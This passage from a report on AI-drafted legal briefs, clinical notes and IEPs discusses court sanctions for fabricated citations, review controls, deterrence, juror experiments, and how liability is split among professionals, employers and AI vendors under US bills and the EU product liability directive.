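There were practical reasons for this tolerance. Trial judges have heavy caseloads, the winning lawyer knows the evidence well, and the loser can object to the draft. Judges could also usually assume that the lawyer had read the cited cases. A lawyer might stretch a precedent in the client's favor, but the judge could allow for that bias.

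AI weakens the last assumption. In *Payne*, the prosecutor's draft favored the prosecution, as such drafts usually do, but it also contained law that nobody had looked up. *Anderson* gives such an order little protection, because it requires deference to findings of fact, while appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves. But this review helps only parties who appeal and whose judges notice the problem.

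Having one side's lawyer draft the order still makes sense when the judge follows the procedure in *Anderson* and announces the result and the reasons first. The judge can then compare the draft with them, and the lawyer's work is mostly writing. The practice is much harder to defend when the judge adopts reasoning that first appeared in the lawyer's draft, particularly in the case of someone serving a life sentence. A judge who signs such an order without reading it also violates the requirement in *Morgan* that the person who decides must consider the evidence and arguments.

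A complete ban on orders drafted by lawyers would go too far. Lawyers for both sides often submit an agreed schedule or a one-paragraph extension, and a trial judge without a law clerk would gain nothing by retyping it. Under a ban, such a judge might even turn to AI to write the longer orders. The Georgia justices allowed the practice to continue and urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that AI may have written them. A stronger rule would require judges to state their own reasons before asking lawyers to draft any contested order.

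### What the new controls would have caught

Several of these cases led to new checks on other people's drafts. Wingate now has his staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to each draft. Goldin's agreement with the New York firm requires it to send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a table of authorities and a copy of each authority.

Attaching copies exposes invented cases early, because the drafter has nothing to attach. That would have stopped some of the citations in *Payne* and *Couvrette*. In *Farris*, where every source was real, someone would still have had to search the copies for the three quotations and read how *Washington* ended. Copies of cases would also not have revealed the main errors in Wingate's order, which concerned the parties and the wording of a state law. To catch those, the drafter would also have to attach the complaint and the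 statute.

The 48-hour rule addresses the problem the Delaware lawyer described, but it is hard to follow when time is short. The New York firm had three business days to write a motion, so the rule would have left it about one day for drafting.

A second reader can help if that person opens the sources. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft before he sees it, and Neals has added more levels of review. Suppose one careful reader catches 60% of false citations. Two equally careful readers working independently would catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, together they would catch 51%, fewer than one careful reader alone. The same risk arises when several lawyers sign a filing, as five did in the Kansas case. A firm can reduce it by naming one person, other than whoever found the citations, to check them and record which sources they opened.

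Relying on opponents to catch errors is not a reliable substitute for checking the draft oneself. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants reported fictitious citations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief. In another case, Payne's lawyer missed fictitious citations even though his client's freedom was at stake.

Written policies can help reviewers know what to look for, but they don't replace the review. Neals has put his ban on AI research and drafting in writing, so an intern can't claim to have misunderstood it, but one who is willing to break an oral rule may break a written one too. The New York firm adopted a zero-tolerance policy with immediate dismissal, which may discourage some people from using AI and others from admitting it. A policy that allows AI but requires staff to mark the passages it wrote would give the signer more useful information.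 Under such a policy, the New York lawyer would have known to check the quotations, and an attending physician could ask the resident which parts of a note came from the scribe and whether anyone had compared them with the recording.

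## Court sanctions and professional discipline for false AI drafts

A lawyer who discovers a false quotation in a filed brief has to correct it, no matter who put it there. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the lawyer should alert the court immediately and ask to file a correct brief. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, added in *Lnu v. Blanche* that the lawyer should tell the other side and disclose where the error came from, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. The court ordered the lawyers in that case to pay $2,500 each and barred them from practicing before it for six months. The judges wrote that lesser penalties might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologized in their motion to correct the brief.

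The lawyer should then ask to withdraw the paper, recheck every authority in it and rewrite whatever the real cases do not support. Corrections often go wrong during rewriting. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted within a day that he had used AI without verifying the citations. But *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer's corrected brief only removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge in *Couvrette* called a similar edit a coverup. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

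The lawyer should also offer to pay what the error cost the other side, but a private deal does not settle the matter with the court. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 2026), two lawyers for a child's parents cited two nonexistent cases and a nonexistent quotation. They agreed to reimburse the school district $1,525.50 to resolve the issue. The judge still ordered them to explain themselves, which cost the district another $5,568.50 in legal expenses.

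### Correcting a visit note or an IEP

A physician who finds an error in a signed note should add a dated correction with their name and leave the original text readable. Medicare's instructions to its reviewers require this, and an unmarked edit can look like a coverup if the patient later sues. The physician also has to find out where the error was copied and tell the patient and any clinicians relying on it. A false aspirin allergy, for example, may already be in a referral letter or another hospital's records. If the note led the practice to bill Medicare for an examination that never took place, the practice must return the money, generally within 60 days of identifying the overpayment.

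Patients can start the process themselves. Under federal privacy rules, a provider has 60 days to act on a patient's request to amend a record and can extend that once by 30 days. If the provider refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement to the file.

A teacher can't fix an IEP alone, because the plan binds the district and the team wrote it. The team can meet again, or the parent and the district can agree in writing to amend the plan without a meeting. Suppose the district discovers in November that the AI draft of Elena's plan left out the audio textbooks her team had agreed on. Amending the plan gets her the books from then on, but she has already spent three months in science without them. The district should offer extra help to make up for that, and a hearing officer could order it to.

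### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 decisions worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, though Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. When Vaquill analyzed the data on October 12, the database included 1,492 American decisions, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers.

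These figures count decisions, not false filings. Charlotin writes that *AI Hallucination Cases* generally lists a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It omits false citations that everyone missed and those that the lawyers resolved between themselves. Many entries record only a warning.

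*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study by Pfefferkorn, examined the lawyers involved in 114 American cases decided up to October 2025. Half of the 129 law offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

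The figures do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Small practices make up much of the profession, and Pfefferkorn did not compare the cases with the number of briefs that firms of each size file. A large firm may also have a cite-checker who catches errors before filing. Still, her explanation is plausible: a lawyer with a heavy caseload and no support staff has the most to gain from AI drafting and the least time to check it.

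### From *Mata* to *Fletcher*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and another signed the resulting brief, which cited seven invented cases. When Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the cases, the judge asked for copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had made up.

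In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had deliberately avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court. He wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

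The lawyer in *Fletcher*, whose reply brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other errors, made the same mistake more than two years later. The judges asked her whether she had used AI and how she had checked the brief. She then admitted using AI, but the court did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She described no steps to verify the brief's factual claims, so the court concluded that she had taken none. It fined her $2,500 and said that the penalty would probably have been lower if she had accepted responsibility.

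In June 2025, about three months before she filed the *Fletcher* brief, a federal magistrate judge in Texas found that she had acted recklessly in another case. He declined to fine her, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence and candor, and she swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce both.

### When a lawyer's license is at stake

A suspension stops a lawyer from earning a living by practicing law, while a fine ends with the case. The Nebraska Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Prososki v. Regan* led to a lawyer's suspension. The lawyer represented Jason Regan, who was appealing his divorce decree. The court listed at least 20 authorities that the lawyer's brief misused, including four fictitious cases. The brief also misquoted a state statute on parenting and two court rules.

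The lawyer said that he had copied sloppily from Westlaw, that his laptop screen had cracked while he was traveling, and that he had filed the wrong draft. He denied using AI. The court did not find the wrong-draft story credible and said its analysis would be the same whether or not he had used AI. It also agreed with courts that treat a failure to verify a brief as a knowing false statement. Otherwise, a lawyer could escape the duty of candor by not checking the brief.

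The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. According to local television reports from April, described in Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026), the lawyer filed an affidavit admitting for the first time that AI had written the brief and calling his lack of candor a "grave error of judgment." Two days later the chief justice suspended him until further notice while the disciplinary case went ahead.

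Other licensing cases have ended in shorter suspensions. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer served 90 days of a year-and-a-day suspension. He had discovered his false citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. In Minnesota, a lawyer who cited two nonexistent cases agreed to a 30-day suspension, which the state supreme court had not yet approved as of October 2026. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer must pay the regulator that amount for the cost of a disciplinary case.

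Judges can start the disciplinary process but do not control it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar, which decides separately whether to seek discipline. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

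In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow who were defending state prison officials, after one of them added false ChatGPT citations to two motions. Judge Anna Manasco considered a fine too weak but did not suspend them. She publicly reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and any other authority that licensed them. She also made them give her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. A referral like this can put a lawyer's license at risk in several states, because many states discipline lawyers they license for misconduct elsewhere.

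### What raises or lowers a penalty

Candor seems to matter most, but it has limits. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who admitted that ChatGPT had generated seven fabricated citations in her brief. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports a $1,000 sanction and a disciplinary referral. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and who, according to the headline, did not apologize. The lawyer in *Johnson* who used ChatGPT admitted it and apologized, but Manasco still removed him from the case.

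Parents sued school districts in both *Moulder* and *Wilkes*, two cases in the federal court in Utah. The court had criticized the parents' lawyers in *Wilkes* for misusing AI in *Moulder*. In *Moulder*, the lawyers accepted full responsibility, bought software to check citations and hired more staff. The judge ordered each of them to take two ethics courses but did not make them pay the district's remaining expenses.

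In *Wilkes v. Canyons School District* (2026), a case in the federal district court in Utah, the parents' 91-page complaint cited three nonexistent cases on the time limit for special education claims. The school district pointed this out, but the parents' lawyer did not respond to the accusation. The judge found that silence particularly troubling and noted the warning in *Moulder*. The lawyer later had to pay the school district $7,000.

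The warning in *Moulder* came in January 2026, after the *Wilkes* complaint was filed in July 2025, so the filing did not disregard it. The warning therefore deserves less weight, though it did give the lawyer a good reason to check other filings. Different judges also decided the two sanctions, which may explain part of the difference between them.

The number of false citations has a less consistent effect on the amount. The lawyer in *Wilkes* paid $7,000 for three false cases, while the lawyer in *Fletcher* paid $2,500 for 21 errors. The *Wilkes* award depended on how much work the false cases caused the district. A large number of errors matters more when a judge decides whether to strike a brief. The Nebraska justices pointed to how widespread the false authority was when they dismissed Regan's appeal.

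Courts can reduce a penalty when a lawyer has already faced other consequences. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal government lawyer filed a brief with fabricated quotations and was not candid about it. The judge wrote that the lawyer's position of trust would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but limited the penalty to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

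### Who bears the loss

Regan's appeal challenged his parenting time and a $60,000 credit to his former wife, among other things. In fairness to him, the Nebraska court checked the case for plain error and found none. Plain error covers only obvious mistakes that would damage the fairness or reputation of the courts. Regan did not get the ordinary review that a competent brief would have given him, though he might have lost the appeal anyway.

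The Wilkes family might have based a real argument on one of the law's two exceptions to its two-year limit. These cover districts that falsely said they had fixed the problem and districts that withheld information they owed the parents. The complaint relied on invented cases about when the two years begin, and the district argued that the family had alleged neither exception.

A client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but usually has to prove that the original case would have succeeded. Proving this is expensive, and money is a poor substitute for lost time with a child or lost years of schooling.

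Judges still have reasons to strike briefs. The other side should not have to answer an argument with no legal basis, or pay to answer it twice. If judges always allowed a second brief, lawyers would risk little by filing an unchecked one. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed one petition and struck a response in another case over false AI citations (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). But when the client had no part in the error, it is better to allow a corrected brief at the lawyer's expense and punish the lawyer separately.

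Opposing parties often lose money as well. The district in *Moulder* spent about $7,094 because of the false citations but recovered only about a fifth of it. In *Noland*, the winning side recovered no fees for dealing with the fabrications because its own lawyers had not noticed them.

People without lawyers have nobody else to blame or sue for false citations, and courts increasingly make them pay. In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a husband and wife to pay the other side's fees for the appeal after they relied on nonexistent authorities, according to California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

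### Whether sanctions deter

American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and Vaquill counted 361 in 2026 by early October. Manasco wrote in *Johnson* that there would be fewer such cases to cite if fines and embarrassment worked.

Robert reports that the number of cases Charlotin logged worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with only 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin may still add recent decisions. Decisions also lag behind filings. The Nebraska court, for example, ruled almost eight months after it received Regan's brief. The decline therefore probably reflects briefs from late 2025 and early 2026.

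Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, not sanctions. The evidence for that is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, more than some earlier versions. Models have improved since then, and many lawyers use paid tools that search real cases. Some errors may also have become too subtle for courts to notice.

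The share of AI-assisted filings with false citations is unknown, and typical fines have not clearly grown. The largest total for an American lawyer's case is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette*, but the median in Vaquill's count is $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. Only 158 of the 587 entries list a meaningful sum.

The best argument for heavier fines is that checking sources can cost a lawyer more than the expected fine. At an assumed $300 an hour, the two hours it takes to open 40 sources are worth $600. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the work unless the chance of a $3,000 fine was above 20%. Doubling the fine would lower that threshold to 10%.

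However, few lawyers reason this way. Many believe that the citations are real, so a larger fine does not deter them. Large fines also fall hardest on solo practitioners, who make up half of the offices in Pfefferkorn's sample. And if lawyers who confess still face a severe fine, some will stay silent and hope no one notices. Any increase in fines should therefore come with a large and predictable reduction for prompt disclosure.

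Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried fixed penalties. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (2025), it charged a lawyer $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for an invented quotation, for a total of $2,000. Courts can apply fixed penalties quickly, and lawyers know what to expect. At Oregon's rates, and without a cap, the 16 quotations in *Fletcher* would have cost $16,000 instead of $2,500. The three cases in *Wilkes* would have cost $1,500, far less than the district's expenses. Fixed penalties would work best as a minimum, with the other side's costs added and a reduction for candor.

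Training is the mildest option. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Pfefferkorn suggests that reaching every lawyer may require mandatory courses in every state and a declaration in every case that the lawyer understands AI can be wrong. She acknowledges that some lawyers would sign it and still file a false brief.

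*Leiske* shows how little general training can achieve. Brinsa writes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm. Lawyers would probably learn more from a course that makes them open the sources cited in one of their own briefs than from one that warns them about hallucinations.

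Raising the chance of detection looks more promising than any of these. In the calculation above, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine, and it also works on lawyers who wrongly trust their drafts. Hicks explains that the nonprofit Free Law Project already offers software that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its database. A court could run every brief through such a tool and return any that cite cases missing from the database before the other side spends money on them. The tool would still miss misquotations of real cases, so judges would need sanctions for those.

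### Why the known cases involve lawyers

The vast majority of publicly known cases of professionals punished over false AI drafts come from law. Physicians and teachers also use AI to draft documents, and studies have found many errors in AI-drafted visit notes, so the difference probably has more to do with how often errors are caught than with how careful each profession is.

Anyone can look up the citations in most court filings, while visit notes and IEPs are confidential. Proving that a note is false usually requires either the recording, which the clinic or vendor may have deleted, or a patient whose memory contradicts the physician's. A judge can punish a lawyer within the same case, while a medical board generally waits for a complaint. The board may then discipline a physician for inadequate records without mentioning that AI wrote them.

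Teachers are even less exposed to punishment, because a hearing officer can act against the district but has no power over a teacher's license. Zirkel (2026), in *Special Education Legal Alert*, presents *Wilkes* as reflecting AI's first appearance in special education litigation, but the false text in that case was in the parents' complaint, not in the boy's IEP.

Hospitals could narrow this gap by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings before deleting them. Districts could likewise check a sample of plans against the children's test results and the team's meeting notes.

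## How liability is divided among professional, employer and vendor

If hospitals and school districts checked samples of signed documents, they would find people harmed by bad drafts. Under current American law, the signer or the signer's employer would usually owe those people a remedy, and the software vendor would rarely have to pay.

### Who pays for a harmful draft

Suppose a physician signs an AI scribe's note that wrongly lists an aspirin allergy. Months later, an emergency physician withholds aspirin because of the note, and the patient's heart attack does more damage as a result.

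To win a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates for that kind of loss. Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that courts have required physicians to keep competent records, and that a documentation error that leads to unnecessary surgery can satisfy the causation requirement. Using AI does not change this, because the physician who signs the note is responsible for it. In the aspirin case, the patient would probably find it hardest to show how much of the damage aspirin would have prevented.

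Unutzer considers the risk of a claim low in any one case but notes that it grows with the number of visits. Taylor and colleagues' figures suggest that a physician gets about one dangerous draft each working day. A physician who catches 95% of these would still sign about a dozen a year.

When the physician is an employee, the hospital is also liable for the physician's negligence, and an insurer usually pays. Many hospital physicians are contractors, which makes the hospital harder to sue. A patient can also accuse the hospital of its own negligence, such as buying an AI scribe without testing it. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, suggested in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy and implement AI poorly.

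Patients whose insurer wrongly denies care may recover much less. If the plan comes from a private employer, federal benefits law usually limits their recovery to the value of the denied care. An insurer that wrongly refused a man two weeks of rehabilitation after a hip operation would owe him only the cost of those two weeks, even if he went home and had a disabling fall.

A client who sues a lawyer over a false brief can usually sue the lawyer's firm too. The client must show that the original case would have succeeded, and many states also require criminal defendants to overturn their conviction or prove their innocence first. John Farris, whose lawyer filed false quotations from Westlaw's CoCounsel, had pleaded guilty and would have little chance of winning such a suit. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) lists Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, as an alleged developer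 of the system, but the penalty fell on the lawyer, who lost his fee. Most states let lawyers practice without malpractice insurance, so a client who wins against a solo practitioner may collect nothing.

In special education, the district owes the remedy, such as extra teaching for Elena if her plan left out the audio textbooks. The district may also have to reimburse private school tuition in more serious cases and pay the parents' legal fees if they win. The IDEA does not provide damages for the harm itself. In *Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court let a deaf student seek damages under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but that claim was also against the district.

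Parents generally cannot recover money from a teacher under the IDEA. The teacher mainly risks being reprimanded or fired and, in a serious case, losing their license. A teacher who entered a child's records into an unapproved chatbot would be at greater risk than one who used an approved tool to write a poor goal, because the district could cite a rule the teacher broke.

### What a claim against the vendor must prove

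A patient could sue the scribe's vendor for negligence, but would have to prove that the company was careless in designing, testing or explaining the software. Under strict product liability, the patient would only have to prove that a defective product caused the harm. But courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods, and companies usually provide AI drafting tools as an online service. According to *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026), software sold as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products.

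Courts may be becoming more open to product liability claims against AI developers. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed such a claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. That chatbot talked directly to a member of the public, while a licensed professional stands between a drafting tool and the person it harms.

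A vendor can cite that professional's role in its own defense. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company meets its duty to warn by informing the physician, who then decides what to tell the patient. The vendor of an AI scribe could argue that it likewise told physicians to check every note, and that the physician's failure to do so was the real cause of the injury.

The patient could reply that the vendor should have expected physicians to miss errors. Someone else's carelessness does not usually excuse a defendant who could foresee it, and vendors sell these tools as a way to save time. Biro's experiment with faulty drafts is good evidence that such misses are foreseeable. Proving the defect would still be difficult, because the model may write a different note if an expert reruns it and the clinic may have deleted the recording.

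Clients and students have an even weaker claim. In most states, product liability law does not compensate for purely financial loss, and a false citation or a poor IEP rarely injures anyone physically. The lawyer or district that bought the tool could instead sue for breach of contract, but the vendor wrote the contract, probably with terms that favor itself.

*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026) quotes typical terms from unnamed vendors, including "Not a substitute for professional clinical judgment" and "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." Silvertooth, a psychiatrist who has served on Texas Medical Board expert panels, says the panels never considered such disclaimers when they judged a physician's care. She warns that agreeing to the terms can even hurt physicians, because they have accepted in writing that the judgment was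 theirs alone.

A patient who never agreed to these terms can generally still sue the vendor. The terms matter more when a hospital that has compensated the patient tries to recover the money from the vendor. Silvertooth suggests that buyers also use each disclaimer as a guide to checking drafts, so that a warning that output may contain errors becomes an instruction to look for them. She also urges vendors to offer real indemnification, a promise to cover losses that their product causes.

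### How jurors judge physicians who use AI

Most malpractice cases settle before trial, for amounts that depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the case of a stroke patient whose radiologist missed a brain bleed.

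When the description did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI wrongly calls a scan clear.

In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always disagreed with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This gives physicians a legal reason to record their own judgment before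 opening an AI draft, but AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the physician's treatment decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, following the advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87. When it recommended the larger dose, following the advice scored 5.09 and giving the standard dose instead scored 4.55, so refusing unusual advice did not protect the physician.

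*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, conducted in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because court-appointed experts carry great weight in German malpractice cases. All three groups again rated following standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. No group rated following nonstandard advice significantly differently from rejecting it.

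Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller among Americans than in 2020, at 0.71 points (5.45 against 4.74) instead of 1.90. The drop may reflect growing skepticism of AI or differences between the two online samples.

None of these experiments tested a physician who signed a faulty AI draft. The participants also read a short summary by themselves, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Still, the results show how a saved draft could become evidence. If an AI scribe recorded a patient's fainting spell and the physician deleted that entry, the patient's lawyer could show the jury both versions. A physician who expects this may leave doubtful statements in the note. Baird told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong push radiologists to go along with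 it, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person closest to an automated system can be blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand.

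An insurer's physician who has one minute per denial fits this description well, as does a physician who signs a note containing an interpreter's mistake. Silvertooth argues that a proper review requires the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to decide. She writes that asking someone to sign without these imposes a reviewer's liability "without the conditions a real reviewer would have." *AI in clinical documentation* (Castro, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the vendor disclaims responsibility, the hospital deploys the tool and the clinician signs.

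Farris's lawyer is a poor fit, because he could have opened the cases his brief cited at any time. Signers like him have the best opportunity to prevent harm, because they know the case, see the document before it takes effect and can refuse to sign it. Holding them liable also simplifies claims, since a patient can sue the physician whose name is on the note without first finding out whether the microphone, the model or the hospital's settings caused the error.

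Liability also gives signers a reason to read the drafts they sign. If a vendor had to pay for every error in its drafts, some signers would stop looking for errors that only they could recognize. But this reasoning holds only if the signer can refuse the draft. A physician whose employer requires an AI scribe and schedules a visit every ten minutes cannot refuse in practice.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

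The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. The American Medical Association has used a similar argument against holding physicians liable for everything an AI tool does.

In this example with invented figures, a hospital's physicians sign 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and 100 of the drafts contain a false drug allergy because the recording missed the patient's answer. The vendor could make the software leave the allergy field blank unless the recording includes one, which would cost $200,000 a year, or $10,000 for each of 20 similar hospitals. The hospital could have the software compare each draft with the patient's existing allergy list. Or the physicians could spend 30 seconds per note confirming the allergies, which would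 together take them 833 hours a year at $150 an hour.

| Who acts | Yearly cost to the hospital's notes | False allergies prevented | Cost per false allergy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $10,000 | 80 of 100 | $125 |
| Employer | $60,000 | 50 of 100 | $1,200 |
| Signers | $125,000 | 60 of 100 | $2,083 |

The vendor should bear this loss. Suppose each false allergy causes $3,000 of harm on average. If nobody else acts, the physicians' check prevents more harm than it costs. But once the vendor has fixed the software, the check would catch only 12 of the remaining 20 errors, at a cost of more than $10,000 each. This calculation understates the value of reading the whole note, because a physician who does so will also catch other errors.

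Who is best placed to prevent an error depends on its cause. Suppose instead that 100 drafts give the wrong dose because the physician changed it after the recording ended. The vendor has no way to know about the change. If the physicians spend ten seconds per note checking the dose and catch 90 of these errors, checking costs about $460 per error caught, and nobody else can do it for less. The employer is best placed to prevent errors caused by haste, because it sets the schedule and the quotas.

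Neither Elish's concern nor the case for holding the signer liable settles who should pay for errors in every draft. Signers should bear the cost of errors they could have recognized from what they knew or could easily look up, such as a case that says the opposite of what the brief claims. Vendors should bear the cost of errors that users cannot reasonably detect, and employers should bear the cost of errors missed because they allowed too little time for review. At present, signers and employers pay for nearly all of these errors.

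A hospital could try to correct this by refusing to buy an AI scribe unless the vendor accepts liability for allergies the scribe records falsely. A large hospital system might succeed, but a solo lawyer who clicks "I agree" cannot negotiate the terms. Judges would also find it hard to estimate these costs in every lawsuit. A simpler rule would let the injured person collect from the signer or employer, who could then recover from the vendor if the signer could not reasonably have found the error.

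### Bills in the United States

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. Under the bill's text, a person could win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care in the design or warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

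The bill would remove several of the obstacles described above. It would count financial injury as harm, so a client who lost a case could sue. It would cover products that are dangerous when people misuse them in a foreseeable way, and signing a draft unread might count as such misuse. It would also bar developers from using contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

A plaintiff who alleges a defective design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Developers also do not have to warn about risks that are "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. A vendor could argue that, after three years of news about fake cases, every lawyer knows a language model may invent a citation.

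A physician or hospital that uses an AI scribe would probably count as a "deployer" under the bill. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the federal claim if the developer is in the case and can pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. This would not end ordinary malpractice claims, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. As of late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill only as introduced.

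Other proposals are less advanced. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a discussion draft that would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, so a hospital or law firm could face new liability too. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI firms but override state AI laws. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A patient harmed by an AI scribe is a third party, because the vendor's customer is the hospital.

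States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, by Leake & Andersson's count, but most do not specify who is liable for a bad draft. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A physician therefore cannot use the defense that an AI scribe acted on its own. Other defenses remain, so the vendor can still argue that the physician was at fault for not reading the note.

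### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further than current American law. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A patient harmed because an AI scribe recorded a false aspirin allergy could claim compensation from the scribe's manufacturer without proving carelessness.

A mistake by the physician would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, and the manufacturer could not limit the patient's claim by contract. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology made a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient would only have to show that a defect was likely. The court would then have to presume that there was one, although the manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption.

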